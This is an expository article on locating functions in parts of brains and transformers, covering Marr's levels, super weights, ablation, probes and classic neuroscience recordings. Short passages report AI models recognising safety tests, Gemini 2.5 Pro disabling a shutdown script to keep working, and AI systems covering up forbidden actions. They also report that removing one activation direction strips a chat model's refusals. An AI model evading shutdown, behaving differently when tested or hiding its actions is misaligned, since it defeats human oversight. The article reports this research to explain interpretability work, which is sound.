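# Implementation-level analysis: finding out which parts of a brain or neural network perform which functions

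## What it means to give a part of a network a function

Implementation-level analysis is the study of which physical parts of a brain or an artificial neural network carry out which steps of what the whole system does. Neuroscientists have done it for more than a century by studying patients with brain damage and animals with electrodes in their brains. More recently, it has been adopted by researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain the behaviour of AI systems from their internal workings. They mainly study the transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. Typical findings are "this neuron detects curves" or "this brain area recognises faces". Claims worded this way can mean quite different things, and evidence that establishes one meaning may not establish another.

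### Marr's three levels

The name "implementation-level analysis" goes back to the neuroscientist David Marr, who argued in *Vision* (1982) that to understand a machine that processes information, we have to understand it at three levels. He explained the levels using a supermarket cash register.

The computational level concerns what a machine does and why. A cash register, for example, adds prices rather than multiplying them because shoppers expect a bill to follow four rules that together define addition: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't change the total, paying for the goods in two piles costs the same as paying for them all at once, and a refund cancels a purchase.

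The level of representation and algorithm concerns how the machine does it. The register needs a way to represent numbers, such as decimal digits, and a procedure for adding them, such as starting with the rightmost digits and carrying one to the next column when the sum exceeds nine. Roman numerals would require a different procedure.

The implementation level concerns the physical things that carry out a procedure. A register full of transistors may follow the same procedure as a child with a pencil, though the two have nothing physical in common. Marr's favourite example was a machine made from a children's wooden construction set that played noughts and crosses by a standard algorithm.

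He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) apply Marr's scheme to AI. In their account, a researcher working at the implementation level asks whether a function can be traced to certain components, whether a component responds to some inputs or tasks and not to others, and whether damaging it impairs one function and spares the rest. The aim is to map components to functions and so show how the components implement the algorithm.

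Marr's levels are levels of analysis, as Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) point out in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, so they don't depend on size. A synapse and a whole brain area differ enormously in scale, but both belong to the implementation level.

Marr described the three levels as "coupled, but only loosely", and warned against inferring algorithms from recordings of nerve cells, especially before knowing what information the system has to represent. But he also said the levels are "not really" independent, because the choice of algorithm depends partly on the hardware. Knowing the hardware therefore narrows down the possible algorithms but does not determine which one the system uses. For example, brains have thousands of times more connections than cells, while a conventional computer has about as many connections as switching elements, so a brain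 suits algorithms that do many things at once.

### Mechanisms and roles

An old metal cash register might have one numbered wheel for each digit of the running total. When the units wheel turns from nine to zero, a tooth on it catches a lever, which pushes the tens wheel forward by one. A spring drives the mechanism, and a paper tape records the running total after each item.

The wheels, tooth and lever form a mechanism. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. The entities here are the metal pieces, and the activities are turning, catching and pushing. They are organised so that the lever sits between the two wheels and moves when the units wheel passes nine. Many philosophers now use a looser definition, given in the Stanford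 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), in which a mechanism consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so as to be responsible for some phenomenon. This definition doesn't require regularity, so it includes mechanisms that work only once.

A mechanism differs from a heap of parts because its parts are organised. Taking the register apart leaves its total weight unchanged but stops it from adding.

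In a diagram of a mechanism such as A → B → C, the arrows stand for activities. Machamer and colleagues treat an arrow whose activity nobody can describe as a gap in the explanation. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, find such gaps throughout interpretability research. Many studies locate a component that affects the output but don't specify how it operates. Verbs such as "encode" and "represent" make this omission harder to notice. For example, "the lever encodes the carry" sounds like an explanation but is less informative than "the lever pushes the tens wheel forward".

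The lever's role is what it contributes. The standard account of roles comes from the philosopher Robert Cummins, whose 1975 paper *Functional analysis* ties every role to a capacity of some larger system. A part x has the role of doing φ in a system s, relative to an explanation of how s does ψ, if x can do φ in s and the explanation is adequate and relies in part on x's ability to do so. In the register, x is the lever, φ is pushing the tens wheel forward, and ψ is adding up prices.

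The heart shows why a part's function depends on the larger capacity being explained. It makes a thumping noise as reliably as it pumps blood, but only the pumping helps explain how the circulatory system moves oxygen and food around the body, so pumping is the heart's role in circulation. Cummins allows that the noise could have a role in some other explanation, such as one of a psychological disposition that depends on hearing one's own heartbeat. So the question "what does this neuron do?" has no answer until someone names the capacity being explained.

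This account seems too permissive, as Cummins himself pointed out. It could explain the circulatory system's capacity to make a throbbing noise by the sound each vessel contributes and the throb the heart supplies, so the heart would seem to have the role of throbbing. Cummins replied that such explanations differ in how much they explain. An explanation is more valuable when the parts' capacities are simpler than the whole's and different in kind from it, and when the arrangement of the parts accounts for much of the whole's capacity. Explaining a noise by smaller noises does poorly on all three criteria, as does claiming that a language model knows geography because its twentieth layer knows geography.

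Craver's *Role functions, mechanisms, and hierarchy* joined the two ideas by treating a part's role as its place in the spatial, temporal and hierarchical organisation of a mechanism. Biology also has a rival, historical sense of "function". A part's "proper function" is, roughly, whatever earlier copies of it did that explains why such parts exist today. Millikan (2021), who developed that notion, thinks it pointless to argue over which analysis is the correct one, since biologists may have use for both. Experiments on a trained network bear most directly on roles in Cummins's sense, because they show what a part contributes now, regardless of why training favoured it.

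A circuit, in the basic sense, is a small set of parts and connections that researchers think produces a given behaviour. The register's circuit for carrying consists of the units wheel, the tooth, the lever and the tens wheel; the tape is not part of it. Researchers can identify a circuit without knowing what role each part plays.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose someone opens the register to find out which part does the carrying. Four different statements about a part could pass for an answer.

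Saying that a part of an adding machine has the function of carrying can mean that the part responds to carrying. A loose cover plate might rattle only when the lever jolts. Its selectivity, the degree to which it responds to some events and not others, would then be perfect, but it would contribute nothing to the sum. Brain scans that compare two tasks give this kind of evidence. Parts of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, are active when people deceive, but He et al. stress that this is a correlation and that researchers still dispute whether the activity matters for deceiving.

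Another is that the part holds information about carrying. The paper tape shows the running total after every item, so anyone who reads it can work out each carry of the day, even though nothing on the tape marks a carry and the machine never reads the tape. To look for such information in a network, researchers train a probe, a small second model that predicts some property of the input from the network's activity. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) describes a strong assumption that often accompanies this method, that a network represents a property exactly when a probe can predict it. A flexible enough probe can learn the prediction task by itself, so its success may reflect the probe more than the network. Mouse brains give a second reason for doubt. He and colleagues report that experimenters can read many kinds of information from neural activity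 all over the brain, but the places where they find it do not always affect behaviour.

A part may also be needed for carrying. Removing the spring stops the register from carrying, but it also stops everything else the register does. Ablation, which means removing a part's contribution and seeing what fails, tests whether the part is needed. It can also miss a part that does perform the function. If the register has a spare lever that engages only when the main one is missing, removing the main lever changes nothing, even though it had performed every carry. Artificial networks can compensate for damage in a similar way, which He and colleagues list among the reasons interventions fail to have the expected effect.

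The last statement, that the part performs the step of carrying, is true only of the lever. It requires more than the other statements do, because there must be an algorithm with the step "add one to the next column", and that step must match the lever. It also predicts that pushing the lever by hand when no carry is due will raise the total by exactly ten. Shaking the cover plate or scribbling on the tape does not change the total, and winding the spring tighter does not add ten to it. Activation patching does a similar test on a neural network by copying a part's activity from one run into another.

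The weaker claims are still useful. A surgeon who knows that a patient needs a patch of cortex for speech can avoid cutting there, and an auditor who wants to count carries can read the tape. The mistake is to have evidence for one claim and state another. A common example is reporting an ablation result as "this part computes X".

### The parts of a transformer

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a transformer holds one vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. It starts as a learned code for the token, r(0), and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward block), which works on each position separately. Layer i changes the stream by addition:

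r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

Here a(i) is the output of the attention block and m(i) is the output of the MLP. In the standard arrangement, the attention output is added to the stream first and the MLP takes the updated stream as input, so m(i) depends on a(i). *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) follows this arrangement for its attention and MLP updates. Each block rescales its input before using it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token.

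Applying the equation layer after layer gives r(L) = r(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(L) + m(L), where L is the number of layers. Because the final vector is a sum, an investigator can examine any term separately. This isn't enough to identify each term's function, because a term from layer 3 may have no direct effect on the output but still matter a great deal if something in layer 10 uses it.

An attention block consists of several attention heads side by side, and a(i) is the sum of their outputs. In the field's shorthand a head "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream by a weight matrix, and "writes" when it adds a vector back. At the current position t, a head reads a query vector q(t). From t and every earlier position s it reads a key vector k(s) and a value vector v(s). The match between query and key, q(t)·k(s)/√d with d the length of those vectors, gives each position a score.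 A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights A(t,s) that add up to one. The head then writes

W_O · Σ A(t,s) v(s)

into the stream at t, where the sum runs over the positions s and W_O is the head's output matrix. Queries and keys settle where information comes from. Values and the output matrix settle what arrives. In "the keys to the cabinet", for example, a head could give most of its weight at "cabinet" to the position of "keys", and bring over the fact that the subject is plural, which would help the model to continue with "are".

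An MLP neuron moves nothing between positions. A plain one takes the rescaled stream x at its own position and computes a single number, its activation:

h = f(w_in · x)

The vector w_in holds the neuron's input weights, and f is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The neuron then adds h · w_out to the stream, so h changes the amount added but not its direction. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), a study of models that take both images and text, defines its neurons this way, with one scalar multiplying one fixed row of the output matrix.

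Many current models use gated neurons, which have a second set of input weights. According to *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025), the Llama and OLMo models use a version with the name SwiGLU, and Gemma uses a close relative. The activation of a SwiGLU neuron is

h = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x), with Swish(z) = z · σ(z)

where σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. *nGPT* (2024) gives the same formula for its baseline transformer. Since h is a product, its sign can go either way. If the gate reads 3 and the input reads −2, Swish(3) is about 2.86 and h is about −5.7, so the neuron subtracts its output vector from the stream. If the gate reads −3 instead, h shrinks to about 0.3. With a plain neuron of the kind that zeroes negative values, "active" always means adding w_out. With a gated one it may mean taking w_out away,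 so a description of what excites the neuron is incomplete without the sign.

### The parts of a brain

A biological neuron is a cell that receives signals on branching fibres called dendrites and sends signals along another fibre, its axon, to the next cell at a synapse. At a chemical synapse, the sending neuron releases neurotransmitter molecules, which drift across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the receiving cell and change its voltage. Machamer and colleagues use this process as their model of a mechanism. Neurons fall into cell types, which differ in shape, chemistry and connections. Some types excite the cells they contact and others inhibit them. An area is a region of brain tissue that anatomists or physiologists treat as a unit, such as the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects.

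Artificial and biological neurons are very different. An artificial neuron computes a weighted sum and applies a nonlinear function, with or without a gate. A biological neuron has compartments with distinct functions and a complex chemistry. He and colleagues note that chemical signals called neuromodulators can switch the same circuit from one function to another.

Brains and artificial networks differ even more in how much access researchers have to them. Anyone with an artificial network's files can record every activation on every input, change any of them, and run the same input again with everything else held fixed. In a brain, instruments capture only a small part of the activity, ethics and technical limits restrict interventions, and the same cell can respond to the same stimulus with different spikes on two occasions. Outsiders also have limited access to a model that a company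 offers only over the internet, though for commercial reasons. Even full access does not by itself reveal what role each part plays. Researchers can record every number in a network and still find neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

### Is the line between algorithm and implementation real?

The simplicity of artificial networks may also weaken Marr's distinction between algorithm and implementation. He and colleagues suggest that the biological detail of a brain offers many ways to implement one algorithm, which keeps the two levels separate. Artificial units are much simpler, and describing what an MLP neuron consists of already means writing down a formula for what it computes.

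Vilas and colleagues take the opposite view. They find the implementation level easy to distinguish because its descriptions use the designers' own terms, such as MLP layers, attention heads and activation functions. The terms are distinctive, but the worry is about the content of the descriptions. Davies and Khakzar observe that, without further interpretation, Marr's levels apply to a trained network only trivially. The vectors count as its representations and the full run from input to output as its algorithm, so applying the levels teaches us nothing.

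One difficulty is that a network's "physical parts", such as its weights and activations, are numbers in a program, one level above the silicon it runs on. An early version of Marr's scheme, in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), includes a level for such parts. It has four levels, including one at which an algorithm is "committed to particular mechanisms", separate from the hardware that realises them. Much interpretability research seems to study networks at this level of mechanisms.

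The distinction matters when different parts could perform the same step. Neuroscientists have found small circuits that perform the same function with widely different patterns of connection, as He and colleagues recount. Two networks trained from different random starting points might likewise add numbers by the same procedure but use different heads. If two networks both copy the previous token before looking for a match, the claim "head 5 in layer 2 does the copying" might still be true of only one of them.

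## Choosing the parts: from synapses to brain areas, from weights to layers

Someone who says "head 5 in layer 2 does the copying" assumes that heads are the right parts to divide the network into. Another researcher might divide the same network into neurons or whole layers, and a brain can be divided in even more ways. The choice matters because a function that looks scattered across thousands of small parts may be the work of one larger part, and a large part may do several unrelated jobs.

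### From ion channels to brain areas

The smallest parts of a brain with a well-established function are single proteins. One is the NMDA receptor, a channel in the membrane of the receiving cell. It opens fully only when neurotransmitter has bound to it and the membrane voltage is already raised, so it detects when these two conditions coincide. In the simulations in *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons*, two inputs close together in time gave a much larger response in cells with NMDA receptors, large enough to make the cell fire.

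Synapses are the next size up, and they store what an animal has learned. After repeated harmless touches, the sensory neurons of the sea slug *Aplysia* release less neurotransmitter onto its motor neurons, and the slug stops withdrawing its gill.

In the textbook view, dendrites only collect inputs for the cell body, which fires if their weighted sum exceeds a threshold θ. Such a unit can't compute exclusive-or (XOR), which means responding to either of two inputs but not to both. Each weight must exceed θ for the unit to fire for either input alone, and θ must be at least zero for it to stay silent without input. The two weights together then also exceed θ, so the unit fires for both inputs. According to *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?*, researchers long thought that XOR needed a more complex structure, such as a network with an extra layer.

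Albert Gidon and colleagues challenged this in 2020. In tissue from layers 2 and 3 of the human cortex, they recorded from a neuron's cell body and one of its dendrites at the same time, and found a new kind of electrical spike, carried by calcium. An ordinary spike is the same size however strong the input, but these calcium spikes were largest when the input just reached threshold and shrank as it grew stronger. One input could therefore set off a large spike in the dendrite and two together only a small one, which is the pattern XOR requires.

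The recordings showed the shrinking spikes, but the XOR result came from a computer model of the cell. According to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, the main dendrite in that model computed XOR, while the cell body behaved more like an OR gate and other branches like AND gates. *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information* says only that the spikes "could support" the computation. Neither the recordings nor the model link this capacity to anything a person does, so its role is unknown. It may also be absent in other species. Rat neurons in the same layers lack the current it depends on, and Fişek and Häusser (2020), in *Are Human Dendrites Different?*, take the first human dendrite recordings as a sign that dendritic computation may differ between species.

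David Beniaguev and colleagues (2021) measured the complexity of a whole neuron by how deep an artificial network must be to imitate it. They trained networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the rat cortex would fire, given its synaptic inputs. The networks needed five to eight layers to imitate the cell well. When the NMDA receptors were removed from the simulated cell, a network with one hidden layer was enough, so most of the depth was needed to reproduce the effects of this one type of channel.

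The number of layers needed to imitate a neuron depends on the modelling, though it is often quoted as a property of the cell. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that Beniaguev's seven-layer network, with 9.2 million adjustable parameters, performed barely better than one with four layers. The paper's own four-layer version needed 31 million parameters, mainly because it divided time into finer steps. *Dendrites and Efficiency* credits Poirazi and Mel (2003) with an earlier estimate of two layers, one for the dendrites and one for the cell body. Studies of that period tried to match a cell's average firing rate, which is easier than matching the timing of each spike. The fact that a seven-layer network can imitate a cell is no reason to expect seven stages inside the cell.

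Whole neurons and larger parts have well-established functions too. In many fish, a single spike in one of two giant neurons, the Mauthner cells, sets off a fast turn away from danger. Hunger depends partly on a cell type, the AgRP neurons of the hypothalamus, and experimenters can make a well-fed mouse eat by activating them.

Some functions are performed by populations of neurons. Neurons in the preBötzinger complex, a small region of the brainstem, fire together in bursts, and each burst starts a breath. The rhythm is a property of the group and would be hard to find by studying its cells one at a time. Other functions can be assigned to brain areas, which are larger still. Damage to part of the primary visual cortex, for example, blinds a person in the matching part of the visual field, but most areas have roles that are harder to state.

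### From single weights to layers

The parts of an artificial network are easier to count. The table gives the numbers for Llama-7B, a language model whose weights Meta released to researchers in 2023.

| Part | Number in Llama-7B | Weights in each |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 6.7 billion | 1 |
| MLP neuron | 352,256 | 12,288 |
| Attention head | 1,024 | 2.1 million |
| Attention or MLP block | 32 of each | 67 million or 135 million |
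| Layer | 32 | 202 million |

Newer models have more of everything. Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, has about 1.6 million MLP neurons and 4,096 heads.

Directions don't fit in the table because there are infinitely many of them. A direction is a fixed combination of the numbers in the residual stream, of which Llama-7B has 4,096 at each position. Andy Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that removing a single direction from the activations of open chat models made them comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Many recent models also have parts larger than a neuron but smaller than a block. These mixture-of-experts models split their MLP blocks into many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts are crucial to such models.

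A single weight can greatly affect a model's performance. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one weight of Llama-7B to zero, and the model produced gibberish. Its average accuracy on seven standard tests fell from 70% to 35%. On one of these, predicting the last word of a passage, it fell from 73.5% to 0.5%. Zeroing 7,000 other unusually large weights instead, some of them larger than this one, lowered average accuracy by less than one percentage point.

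The weight is one entry in the output vector of an MLP neuron in the third layer. The neuron's activation is already large, and the weight turns it into a huge value at a single coordinate of the residual stream. This value stays in the stream through all later layers, whatever the prompt. When Yu and colleagues zeroed the weight but restored the huge value, average accuracy recovered to about 50%, so the value accounts for roughly two fifths of the damage. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81%, but without the weight its top prediction is "the", at 9%.

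This shows that the model needs the weight, much as the cash register needs its spring, but not that the weight performs any particular step. Qiu proposes a role for such extreme values in *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*. Each block of a transformer rescales its input according to the input's overall size, so one huge value shrinks all the others. If Qiu is right, the super weight helps set the scale of the other values in the stream, which would explain why almost every ability suffers without it.

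The finding has held up where researchers repeated the experiment exactly. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed the weights that Yu's team had listed for five models, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-7B, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from under 10 to about 42,000. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell only from 73% to 61%, so how important a part appears depends a good deal on the test.

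Subramanian and colleagues also report no effect in five other models, and conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal. But they chose the weights in those models by size alone, whereas Yu's team had looked for sudden spikes in the activations. The five models may therefore have super weights that choosing by size missed. The result does confirm that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance.

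### What makes a unit a good choice

The architecture singles out some units, but it gives no reason to treat the first coordinate of the residual stream as a more natural part than any other direction. Suppose the stream has only two numbers, x = (1, −1), and a neuron reads it with the weights w = (2, 1). The neuron's input is w · x = 2 − 1 = 1. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees changes the stream to (1.41, 0) and the weights to (0.71, 2.12), but the neuron's input is still 1. Someone could rotate the whole residual stream of a model like Llama in this way, adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the model would behave exactly as before.

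MLP neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, so rotating their activations changes what the model does. Suppose two neurons that replace negative values with zero receive the inputs 1 and −1. Their activations are (1, 0), and rotating those by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating the inputs first gives (1.41, 0), which the neurons leave unchanged, so the two results differ. Researchers say that the neurons form a privileged basis. Attention heads stand out for a similar reason, since each has its own softmax, but the individual numbers inside a head's value vector don't.

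A privileged basis is a reason to look at neurons first, though a single neuron may still not make sense. Directions can differ in practice even without a privileged basis. For example, the super weight writes its huge value to one particular coordinate of the stream, although the architecture gives no coordinate a special role. A likely cause is Adam, the usual optimisation method in training, which scales its steps separately for each coordinate.

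Similarly, in a brain, the threshold at the cell body is a good reason to treat whole neurons as units. By the same reasoning, the calcium spikes Gidon reported are a reason to count some dendrites as units too.

Good units also let researchers explain a behaviour using only a few of them. Neurons meet this standard better than many people expected. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a blog post by testingthewaters, reports a finding by the interpretability company Goodfire that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. That figure is an average, though, so a neuron that hardly matters for most text might still be essential for some rare behaviour.

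The description of each unit should be short as well. "Layer 12" is a short name, but a full account of what a layer does could fill a book. A weight is a single number, but there are 6.7 billion of them. Neurons fall somewhere in between, and the length of a neuron's description depends on how much of its behavior the description has to cover. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* mentions a neuron that responds most strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. "Detects the *Titanic*" summarizes its strongest responses fairly well but not its weaker ones. Researchers disagree about whether neurons or learned features give the better descriptions overall.

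Smaller parts also take longer to test because there are more of them. If one run of Llama-7B takes a tenth of a second, removing each part in turn would take about three seconds for the layers, under two minutes for the heads, ten hours for the neurons and 21 years for the weights. Testing every pair of heads would take more than 14 hours, and testing every pair of neurons nearly 200 years. Researchers who study small parts therefore need a shortcut. Yu's team found the super weight from the spikes in a single run, without testing the other weights one by one.

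### The mapping problem

These criteria all concern the parts, but an implementation claim also includes the step that a part performs, and the steps need choosing too. In 2012 David Poeppel, who studies speech and language in the brain, called the difficulty of relating parts to steps the "mapping problem". He distinguished it from the "maps problem" of finding out where in the brain something happens, which could be solved completely without showing how it happens.

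In 2005, Poeppel and the linguist David Embick had set out the problem by comparing two lists. The linguist's list has items such as syllables, noun phrases and clauses, and operations such as putting two elements together. The neuroscientist's list has dendrites, neurons and cortical columns, and processes such as synchronised firing. Nobody knows how to match the entries on one list to those on the other. It would be odd to look for the neuron that handles noun phrases, and almost as odd to ask what a cortical column contributes to grammar. Poeppel and Embick suggested that linguists should break their operations down into ones simple enough for a circuit of neurons to carry out. Neuroscientists would have to describe their parts by the computations those parts perform.

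This approach has gone furthest with speech segmentation. A listener has to cut a continuous stream of sound into pieces before recognising words. Looking for neurons that cut sound into stretches of about a fifth of a second is much more promising than looking for neurons that understand a sentence. Syllables arrive roughly four to eight times a second, and the auditory cortex has a rhythm at about the same rate, the theta rhythm, which tends to line up with the rises and falls in the loudness of speech. Anne-Lise Giraud and David Poeppel proposed in 2012 that this rhythm does the cutting, with each cycle marking out one syllable-sized piece, while faster rhythms handle the details within it.

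In 2009 Oded Ghitza and Steven Greenberg played people sentences sped up to three times the normal rate, which made many of the words unintelligible. When they cut the fast speech into short pieces and put silences between the pieces, listeners understood far more of the words, even though the silences added no information about them. Listeners did best when the pieces arrived at close to the normal syllable rate. We would expect this if the brain takes in speech in packets at a limited rate.

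But the experiment doesn't show that a brain rhythm does the packaging. Each syllable begins with a jump in loudness, which causes a response in the auditory cortex. A series of these responses would line up with speech just as well and look much like a rhythm in a recording. Activity after the speech stops can help distinguish the two explanations, because only a true oscillation should continue for a few cycles. Sander van Bree and colleagues reported in 2021 that rhythmic activity did outlast intelligible speech. That supports a true oscillation, but to show that the rhythm divides the sound, experimenters would have to shift it and find that the boundaries shift too.

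Interpretability researchers have the same problem with words like "deceive" and "plan", which describe what a whole model does. He et al. divide deception into smaller questions, such as how the model represents the true state of the world and how it represents an intention to deceive. The answers might correspond to identifiable parts of a network, but this is not guaranteed.

### When the tool picks the unit

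Researchers often choose a unit because their tool works at that scale, before asking which unit suits their question. A brain scanner averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons or more at each point, so researchers who use scanners write about areas. Those who use fine electrodes write about single cells, and those who record electrical activity through the scalp write about rhythms. They may all be right, but agreement within each group is weak evidence that it has found the natural unit.

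Better tools don't necessarily fix this. Biologists have mapped the neurons and connections of the worm *C. elegans*, but He and colleagues point out that the full map was not enough to explain how the worm behaves.

Something similar happened with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that researchers train to represent a model's activations as a few active features. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on them, measuring progress by how accurately the features reproduced the original activations and how few were active at once. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post, the team concluded that it had learned little from these scores about whether the features were useful. It learned more from tasks with a clear outcome. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on a few features would handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly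 didn't. The team still considers sparse autoencoders a powerful way to discover things that nobody thought to look for.

### Two laboratories change their priorities

In the same post, the team, led by Neel Nanda, also announced that it had moved most of its effort away from complete reverse engineering, which means explaining a network part by part. It now thinks that goal is far out of reach.

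Several of its reasons concern the parts themselves. Networks seem to store features as overlapping directions, sometimes spread over several layers. Sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of disappearing. When researchers remove one part, others compensate, which makes the results of interventions harder to interpret. Much of the behaviour that now matters spans long written reasoning and many calls to outside tools, so explaining a single pass through the network would cover only a small part of it.

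The team now starts from a practical problem and tries the simplest method first. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had stopped misbehaving altogether in some of the company's safety tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from its activations, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the researchers didn't need to work out which heads and neurons produced it.

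Sometimes the simplest method is to read a model's written reasoning and test a change to its instructions, without examining the network's parts. DeepMind's researchers did this to find out why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished its maths problems. Its reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied.

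One critic, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that planning research around expected impact steers people away from such discoveries. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but expects that plenty will do so anyway because they enjoy it. It calls complete reverse engineering "one bet among several" and doesn't want work on it to stop. Cammarata is more hopeful about complete reverse engineering because he finds most neurons interpretable as they are.

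Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. For most of its history, the team had tried to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these interact. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who only read a model's written reasoning may miss more. Another reason is the need to find out why AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

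The team's new work therefore includes monitoring models for unstated bad intentions, tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, and studying how models think at levels of description other than the component. These aims change what researchers need to show. For example, a monitor must read information from the activations reliably, which it can do even if nobody knows which part performs which step.

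The Jacobian lens, one of the team's newer tools, estimates how small changes in the activations at a middle layer affect what comes later, averages these estimates over many token positions, and uses the result to read out the concepts present at that layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts the activations into clusters and mostly discards those that give poor readouts. In their tests, it more reliably detected the intermediate concepts a model used in its reasoning. The unit of analysis is a direction at a whole layer, and the readout doesn't show which heads and neurons produced the concept.

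## Measuring what a part responds to and what it outputs

After choosing a part, researchers can start by recording which inputs make it active and working out what its activity adds to the output. They can do both without changing the system.

### Tuning curves

A tuning curve is a graph of how strongly a part responds as one property of the input changes. To measure one, an experimenter varies that property, holds the others fixed, and averages the response over repeated trials. The curve peaks at the input the part responds to most, and a narrow curve means the part is selective.

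In a classic study of the cat's primary visual cortex, *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) recorded from several hundred cells and studied 45 of them for two to nine hours each. They shone a small spot of light on one place after another and marked where it raised or lowered a cell's firing rate. Light in a tall, narrow strip excited one cell, and light on either side of the strip inhibited it. They then centred a slit of light on the strip and rotated the slit in steps. The cell fired strongly when the slit was vertical and not at all when it was horizontal, so a plot of the cell's firing against the slit's angle peaks at vertical.

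The map made with spots explains why the response peaks for a vertical slit. A vertical slit covers the excitatory strip and misses the inhibitory regions beside it. A horizontal slit covers a little of the strip and more of the inhibitory regions, and the effects cancel. Other cells responded well to a boundary between light and dark if it was in exactly the right place, which is why people often call them "edge detectors".

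A tuning curve shows only how a part responds to the properties that the experimenter thought to vary. One of Hubel and Wiesel's cells didn't respond to stationary spots, but fired when a slit moved up and to the right. An experimenter who used only stationary spots would have found a flat curve and might have concluded that the cell had nothing to do with vision.

The problem is worse in higher visual areas, where there is no short list of properties like angle and width. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) uses sentences instead of curves to describe neurons in the macaque visual area V1 and the higher area V4. An automated system describes what activates and suppresses each neuron, and an image generator turns the descriptions into new pictures. In V4, the activating pictures drove 96.1% of neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, and the suppressing pictures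 pushed 97.6% below the 5th percentile. Random images had these effects on about 10% of neurons. The method depends on "digital twins", models that predict how the recorded neurons respond, so it can only be as good as their predictions.

### Cells for places and people

In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported that some cells in a rat's hippocampus fire mainly when the rat is in a particular place. According to the magazine The Psychologist, they put electrodes into 23 rats and recorded while each one explored a 24 by 36 centimetre platform. The tuning curve of one of these cells, called place cells, is a map of its firing rate at every position.

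*The hippocampus as a spatial map* also drew on studies of brain damage. Rats with a damaged hippocampus do badly in mazes, perhaps because they have lost their map of the surroundings. The recordings fit that theory, but alone they couldn't show that rats use these cells to find their way.

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) reported the best-known selective cells in humans in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. They studied eight people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find where the seizures began. In a first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. The team picked out the pictures that had made at least one cell respond, and in a later session showed three to eight different views of what each one depicted. Every picture appeared six times, for one second each time.

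The electrodes picked up 993 units: 343 single cells and 650 small groups of cells whose signals the equipment couldn't separate. Of the 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and those 132 responded on average to only 2.8% of the pictures. One cell in the right hippocampus responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in costume as Catwoman, and her written name. It did not respond to other people dressed as Catwoman.

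The measure of this selectivity was the chance that a random picture of Berry gets a stronger response than a random picture of something else. It is 0.5 for a cell whose firing is unrelated to her and 1 for a perfect detector, and this cell scored 0.99. To count as invariant, a unit had to score higher for its person or object than for any of 99 randomly chosen groups of pictures, and 51 units did.

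Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim to have found cells that each stand for one person. Eight of the 51 responded to two people or things, and half an hour of testing covers only a tiny part of what a person can recognise. They also thought it suspicious that they had found effective pictures so quickly. If a patient could recognise 10,000 people and things, and each cell stood for just one of them, 94 pictures would include the right one for fewer than 1% of cells. Yet 64 of the 343 single cells, about 19%, responded to at least one picture. The team had chosen some of the pictures after interviewing the patients, which would raise the expected percentage, but probably not by that much.

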